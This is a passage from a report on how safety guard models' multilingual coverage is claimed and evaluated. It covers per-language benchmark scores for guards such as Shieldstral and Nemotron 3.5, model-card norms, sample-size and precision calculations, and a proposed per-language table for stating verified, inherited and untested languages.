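| Shieldstral, 3B | 91.4 | 77.9 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 4B | 88.7 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.7 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 56.9 | 51.5 | 42.8 | 48.0 |

Shieldstral's list of twelve languages fits these results fairly well. Nine of them have their own scores, from 77.9 in Arabic to 91.4 in English. Indonesian, the only separately scored language that Mistral left off the list, scored by far the lowest. But the other three on the list, German, Portuguese and Dutch, have no separate scores because the researchers counted them among the "Others". That group's average of 68.7 doesn't show whether the guard is as good in these three as in French or Italian.

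Part of the drop in Indonesian comes from the test. PolyGuardPrompts has no Indonesian, so the Indonesian scores come from RTP-LX alone, where Shieldstral does worse on prompts and better on responses. Indonesian is its lowest-scoring language for prompts, at 55.5, and its highest for responses, at 94.1. The test can't explain the whole drop, though, because the other guards were tested on the same prompts. Shieldstral scores 2.7 points above Nemotron 3.5 in English but 21.5 points below it in Indonesian.

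Mistral's main selling point in its launch post, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), is that the guard matches or beats open guards up to seven times its size. However, 11 of the 13 text benchmarks in the technical report are only in English. On Indonesian prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large, scores 23 points higher. Mistral says at the end of the post that it is "continuing to push on multilingual coverage", but readers have to open the technical report to find out where the guard is weak.

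It is also unclear whether the list of twelve languages covers policies or only the messages Shieldstral judges against them. Each policy is written as a yes/no question, and all the samples on the card are in English. An operator in Cairo might write the policy in Arabic, and tests of other guards have shown that changing the policy's language can change the verdicts. Mistral also warns that "transliterated text", which it groups with adversarial inputs, can make the guard less reliable. Many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters without trying to evade anything, so the claim for Arabic may not extend to an ordinary way of writing it.

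A guard model's list of claimed languages can also be too short. NVIDIA's pages don't claim Indonesian for Nemotron 3.5, yet the guard scores 77.0 in it, about the same as Shieldstral scores in Arabic, which Mistral does claim. These results are somewhat credible because they come from a competitor with no reason to favor NVIDIA's guard.

Even so, the scores don't support Codersera's claim of strong transfer to 140 languages. The "Others" group includes German, Hindi and Thai, which NVIDIA lists, and the tests cover only a few dozen languages in all. The scores also don't separate misses from false alarms. The closest evidence for less-resourced African languages comes from CultureGuard, an earlier NVIDIA guard trained on much of the same data. When Abdullahi and colleagues tested it entirely in African languages, it did no better than flagging every conversation. Nemotron 3.5 may do better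 because it has a different backbone, but an operator would need to test it.

### Should developers state inherited coverage?

For most languages, the backbone's pretraining languages are the best information available. Suppose an operator in Laos has to choose between two guards that nobody has tested in Lao. If one developer states that its guard's backbone was pretrained on Lao, and the other guard's backbone was not, the first guard is probably the better choice. Omitting this from the card would give the operator less information without making the choice safer.

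Inherited claims are also often correct. A card that listed only CREST's training languages would leave out French, Italian and Portuguese, where the larger version scored as well as it did in German and Spanish. An operator who relied on such a card might pick a worse guard or use none.

Claiming support for a language is also useful because it can lead to a test. If DuoGuard's developers had claimed only four languages, its low scores in Italian and Portuguese might never have been discovered.

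The main objection is that readers take a statement about pretraining as a promise about safety. Among those who repeated the claims for DuoGuard and Nemotron 3.5, Mozilla.ai kept the distinction between inherited and trained coverage. Bansal and Mishra dropped it, although they build guards themselves and describe cross-lingual transfer in detail in the same paper. Codersera mentioned the distinction but still cited the inherited languages as a reason to deploy worldwide. These are only three cases, and nobody seems to have surveyed buyers. But if specialists can count inherited languages as supported, a buyer with less background probably will too.

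Such a mistake can last, because missed harm is hard to notice. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day in an inherited language, 100 of them harmful. A guard with a false-positive rate of 20% would block 1,980 harmless messages a day, and the operator would soon hear about it. A guard with no false positives and a recall of 30% would let through 70 harmful messages a day. The people who sent them wouldn't complain, and the guard's log would contain only the 30 it caught. The clearest published failures outside the training languages, DuoGuard's in Italian and the English-only NVIDIA guard's in Arabic, were mostly misses.

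Listing the backbone's languages on a guard's card would help buyers, as long as they understood what the list meant. Opponents can argue that the list adds little except the suggestion that the guard works in those languages, since buyers can look them up if the card names the backbone. This argument is only partly convincing, because many buyers won't look them up, and neither Qwen nor Google made it easy to find a complete list for its model.

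Long inherited lists also put careful developers at a disadvantage. A team that tests its guard in twelve languages and claims twelve will look worse in a comparison table than one that tests four and claims 29. Adding an inherited language to the list takes no work, while a proper test of both error rates requires labelled data and people who speak the language. If buyers choose by the number of languages claimed, developers have little reason to pay for those tests.

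How long a model card's language list should be depends on how operators use it. A longer list helps those who use it to decide which guards to test, because it may lead them to one that works, but a shorter list is better for those who rely on it instead of testing. The operators who skip testing probably include many small services in low-resource languages, which have the fewest ready-made tests.

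## How a model card should state and support a language claim

A model card can serve both kinds of operator if it keeps the long list of languages and gives the evidence for each one. Existing documentation norms cover most of what such a card needs, although they rarely mention languages.

### What existing norms ask for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record to accompany a trained model. It recommended that developers report results by group instead of giving one overall score, and name any relevant groups missing from the test data. For classifiers, it recommended reporting both false positives and false negatives, explaining the choice of threshold and adding confidence intervals where possible.

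Their sample card for a smile detector follows this advice. It gives error rates by age and gender at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% intervals, and notes that the test covers neither race nor skin type. But they were thinking of cultural, demographic and physical groups, and their sample card for a toxicity classifier doesn't name a language. That omission was common at the time. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, cite surveys of two conferences in which 33% to 81% of papers failed to name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

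Bender and Friedman wanted the documentation of every language system to describe its training and test data. They recommended identifying the language with a prose description and a tag from BCP-47, a standard that can also mark region and script. For example, "hi-Latn" means Hindi in Latin letters, and "ar-EG" means Egyptian Arabic. They also wanted the documentation to say who wrote and labelled the text and, for a dataset built from older ones, where the older material came from. For a translated harm set, this would point readers to the English original. They found it more informative to say that a detail is unavailable than to leave it out.

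Hugging Face, the site that hosts DuoGuard and many other open guards, asks for much less. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* has a single field for languages, which doesn't separate training languages from tested ones. The template recommends breaking down results by relevant factors but notes that developers mostly use the section for aggregate scores. According to *Model Cards*, developers can also put language codes in a card's header, and users can filter models by this metadata. A guard fine-tuned in Finnish and one whose backbone was only pretrained on some Finnish can therefore carry the same tag. The suggested codes come from ISO 639-1, a two-letter standard with no code for Konkani or Dogri. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* explains that the card itself is optional.

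*Position* (2026) compares several documentation frameworks and classifies reporting results by subgroup as only "recommended" in model cards. Its proposed replacement, the fairness card, would require it. Mustafa and Wu want safety benchmarks to report results for each language by default.

The European Commission published the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025). The code's *Model Documentation Form* gives language as one example of what developers might cover in a general description of their training, testing and validation data. Developers give this description to regulators on request, but not to companies that build on the model. The form has no field for results by language, but it requires developers to tell those companies which model,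 if any, they fine-tuned to make their own.

The code probably does little for buyers of guard models. A narrow classifier like DuoGuard may not count as a general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces part of the code, also shows that a developer who fine-tunes a model has to document only the modification, and that most free and open-source models are exempt. The most useful provision lets a company building on a covered model ask for further information it needs to understand the model's limitations, which the developer should normally provide within 14 days. A guard developer could use this to ask how well a backbone handles Lao.

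### What it takes to verify one language

To verify a language, a developer needs both harmful and benign messages in it. Native speakers should write or at least correct them, because translated tests miss slang and local harms. The benign messages should include both ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the developer should report a separate false-positive rate for each kind. DuoGuard's rates on two sets of harmless prompts differed so widely that a combined rate would depend heavily on the mix of prompts.

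A second native speaker should then label every message under the same written policy, without seeing the first speaker's labels. If the two often disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and a guard's score would partly depend on whose labels the developer used.

Before running the test, the developer also has to state the required recall and false-positive rate and fix the threshold. Any tuning needs separate messages, because choosing the threshold that scores best on the test messages would make the guard look better than it is. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that such design choices affect the conclusions people can draw, and recommends documenting them.

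### How many messages are enough

A guard with a true recall of 90% has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching all of n harmful messages, which is 4.7% when n = 29. A guard with lower recall has a smaller chance. Catching all 29 therefore supports a recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Supporting a recall of at least 95% at the same confidence takes 59 messages with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

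These are the smallest tests that could support the claim, and good guards will often fail them. A guard with a true recall of 95% has a 23% chance of catching all 29 messages. If the developer allows one miss, the test for 90% recall needs 46 messages.

A larger test leaves room for more misses and gives a useful estimate of the error rates. If a guard has a measured rate p on n messages, the 95% margin of error is about

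±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Messages of each kind | Margin at 90% recall | Margin at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±4.3 points |
| 300 | ±3.4 points | ±2.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±1.4 points |

With 300 harmful messages, a measured recall of 90% could mean a true recall anywhere from 87% to 93%. To support a claim of at least 90%, the guard would have to catch about 93% of the messages. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives a margin of error of zero for a guard with no misses. In those cases, developers should use an exact or Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include.

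Small differences between languages may also be due to chance. If a guard's true recall is 90% in both Hindi and Thai, its measured recall on 300 messages in each language could differ by nearly 5 points.

These calculations assume that the messages are independent draws from the kind of text the guard will receive. If one person writes 300 prompts by varying 30 templates, the test contains much less information than 300 unrelated prompts would, and the true margin of error is wider than the calculated one. Increasing the sample size does not correct the error that comes from testing on messages unlike real ones.

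A developer who claims 140 languages needs 84,000 test messages, at 300 harmful and 300 benign per language. Testing that many languages also lets some pass by chance. If the guard's recall were just below the standard in all 140, about seven would still pass the recall test at 95% confidence.

### The price of false alarms

Most traffic is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If a share h of the messages is harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

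precision = recall × h / (recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h))

With 1% harmful traffic, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The table shows how precision changes with the false-positive rate for 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| False-positive rate | Harmful messages flagged | Benign messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
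|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. Even if a guard caught every harmful message, only 17% of its flags would be correct at a 5% false-positive rate.

A test with 300 benign messages is therefore rather small. If its measured false-positive rate is 5%, the true rate could be from about 2.5% to 7.5%, and the share of flags that are correct could be from 27% to 11%. To support a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the guard would have to process 299 benign messages with no false alarms, or 473 with one. Benign messages are usually easier to collect than harmful ones, so developers should include more of them.

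Few benchmarks help developers measure how often a model wrongly blocks or flags harmless content. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five measured this systematically. One of them, RTP-LX, found that Gemma 2B, a small general model, labeled up to 40% of harmless text as toxic.

### A proposed language table

The format below combines these norms and calculations. It is this report's own, not an existing standard. Each row covers one language. The first two rows describe the smaller DuoGuard, and the third uses invented figures to illustrate a verified language. In that row, the buyer requires a recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

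| Language | Backbone lists it | In fine-tuning data | Test sets | Origin of the test text | Size | Recall | False-positive rate | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | yes | yes | six, including XSTest and RTP-LX | four of the six translated from English | not stated | not published | not published | 0.5 suggested | trained and tested, not verified |
| Italian | yes | no | six, including Aegis 2.0 and HarmBench | machine-translated from English | not stated | not published | not published | 0.5 suggested | inherited and tested, not verified |
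| Invented example | yes | no | one, made for this guard | written by native speakers | 300 harmful, 300 benign | 94% (91–96%) | 2% (1–4%) | 0.5 | verified |

The French row uses test results from Deng and colleagues, who developed DuoGuard, and the Italian row uses results from Bansal and Mishra. The recall and false-positive cells are empty because both teams published only F1 for these languages, and readers can't calculate either rate from F1 alone. The developers could easily fill them in, since the predictions used to compute F1 also give recall and, if the test set has benign items, the false-positive rate.

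Even the French F1 is uncertain. Deng and colleagues give averages of 71.9 for French and 73.9 for German in one table, but the six German scores in another table average 71.9, so the two languages may have been swapped. A card with one row per language, linked to the results file, would make such errors easier to find.

The fine-tuning column gives buyers information missing from the backbone column, because training examples in a language can improve a guard's score in that language. Deng and colleagues started with 183,919 French examples, 8.9% of their collected data, and added synthetic ones later. In a separate experiment, they trained a version on English alone, which scored 51.3 on a French translation of OpenAI's moderation test. Adding the French examples raised this to 65.2. It also raised the Spanish score by 7.4 points and the German score by 12.9, although that version had no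 training data in either language. A card should also include results like these, because they show how well the guard transfers to languages left out of training.

A list of training sources also shows which tests a buyer can still trust. DuoGuard's training data included the French part of Aya Red-teaming, one of the few harm datasets that native speakers wrote. A good score on that part would therefore be weak evidence that DuoGuard handles new French messages well.

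The table should include the guard's version and the test date, because results can change between versions. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of the toxicity classifier in their sample card and found that the first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the later one performed much more evenly across identity terms. An old row can overstate or understate how well the current guard handles a language.

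### Objections to verifying each language

The most obvious objection is cost. Mustafa and Wu report that the RTP-LX team paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. If it takes five minutes to write a message and one minute for each of two other speakers to label it, a test of 600 messages would take 70 hours and cost between about $1,300 and $3,800 in wages. For 140 languages, wages would total between about $186,000 and $529,000, before recruitment, management and support for people who read abuse all day. A large company could afford that, but a university group probably couldn't.

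However, a developer needs to do this work only for the claims it wants to call verified. Doing it for a dozen languages would cost roughly $16,000 to $45,000. Several developers could also share one test, as long as its owners kept some of the messages private to keep them out of training data. For some languages, finding qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. There are research networks that could help, since nine of the ten general benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review focus on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety benchmarks.

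A second objection is that strict rules would discourage developers from releasing guards for small languages. If a card could list only verified languages, a developer might drop Assamese even though the guard works fairly well in it, and Assamese speakers would have no guard. This is a good argument against requiring verification before release, but not against labelling, because a developer can publish the guard, list Assamese and write "untested" beside it.

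A model card that labels its languages honestly would still look worse than a competitor's card with a long list of inherited languages. Hugging Face could reduce this problem by replacing its single language tag with separate tags for the languages a model was trained on and those it was tested in. Users could then search for guard models tested in Finnish without seeing those that only inherited it, which would give developers a reason to test.

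The third objection, that people disagree about what counts as harmful, is harder to answer. Without a shared definition, "verified in Indonesian" may mean little. Mustafa and Wu cite research showing that perceptions of a harm's severity differ systematically between countries. A guard could meet one operator's standard in Indonesian and fail another's on the same messages.

It is best to verify a guard for a language under a stated policy. The card would link to that policy, and an operator with different rules could have a native speaker relabel the same messages. At one minute per message, relabeling 600 messages takes ten hours, far less than writing a new test. Relabeling works only if the set already contains the local harms the operator cares about. Messages on which native speakers disagree could go in a separate group, since a single error rate would hide the disagreement.

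### Sampling languages and using outside testers

A developer who can't test every language can test a random sample. Suppose the developer picks 25 of 140 languages at random and the guard meets the standard in all of them. If 15 or more of the 140 fell short, the chance that the sample would miss them all would be at most about 4%. The developer could therefore claim with 95% confidence that at most 14 languages fall short, setting aside errors in the individual tests. Testing the sample would take 15,000 messages instead of 84,000, but it wouldn't identify which languages fall short, so the other 115 would still need the label "untested".

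Random selection of languages matters because developers will be tempted to choose those with ready-made tests and plenty of text, where guards tend to do best.

Sampling by language family or by similarity in the backbone, as Bansal and Mishra did for CREST, makes better use of a small budget. But a good result in one language is weak evidence for a related language with much less text, as IndicGuard's gap between Nepali and Konkani showed. It would be better to test the language with the least pretraining text in each group. If the guard does well there, it will probably do well in the others. If it fails, the developer can then test the languages with more text.

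Outside testers can fill rows that a developer leaves empty. They are also more credible, because a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and recommended third-party audits as a complement. DuoGuard's Italian score came from outside testers, though they were developers of a competing guard.

Pakzad and Nissani at Mozilla.ai offer a better example. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes how native speakers from Respond Crisis Translation, a group of volunteer and professional translators, scored chatbot answers to 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. The team published the results as open data on terms agreed with the evaluators, and turned recurring failures into written policies for guards. The labelled answers could also be used to test output guards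 in these languages, although the native speakers scored chatbots rather than guards.

### What to do in an untested language

An operator who finds "untested" beside a language can learn a lot from a small test that takes an afternoon. If a native speaker writes 30 harmful messages that fit the product and the guard catches only 20, the operator can rule out a true recall of 90%, because a guard with that recall would catch 20 or fewer in only about one in 2,000 such tests. Catching all 30 would be encouraging, but the test would not measure false alarms.

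To measure false positives, the operator can run the guard on ordinary traffic without letting it block anything, and have a native speaker read what it flags. Finding misses by reading unflagged messages is much slower. If 1% of messages are harmful and the guard catches 30% of them, only about 0.7% of the unflagged messages are harmful, and the reader would have to read about 425 unflagged messages for a 95% chance of finding one. It is quicker to read messages that score just below the threshold, or those that a second guard flags after translation into English, but neither sample will give an unbiased estimate of recall.

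If the guard is weak in a language, adjusting its threshold may help, but only if its scores have shifted and still separate harmful messages from harmless ones. Otherwise the operator can use another guard, send doubtful messages to human reviewers or offer a more limited product in that language. A chatbot that answers only questions about train times, for example, gives users fewer chances to get dangerous help than one that will discuss anything.

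Until someone has measured the false-positive rate, the operator shouldn't punish users based only on the guard's output, because most of the messages it flags may be harmless.
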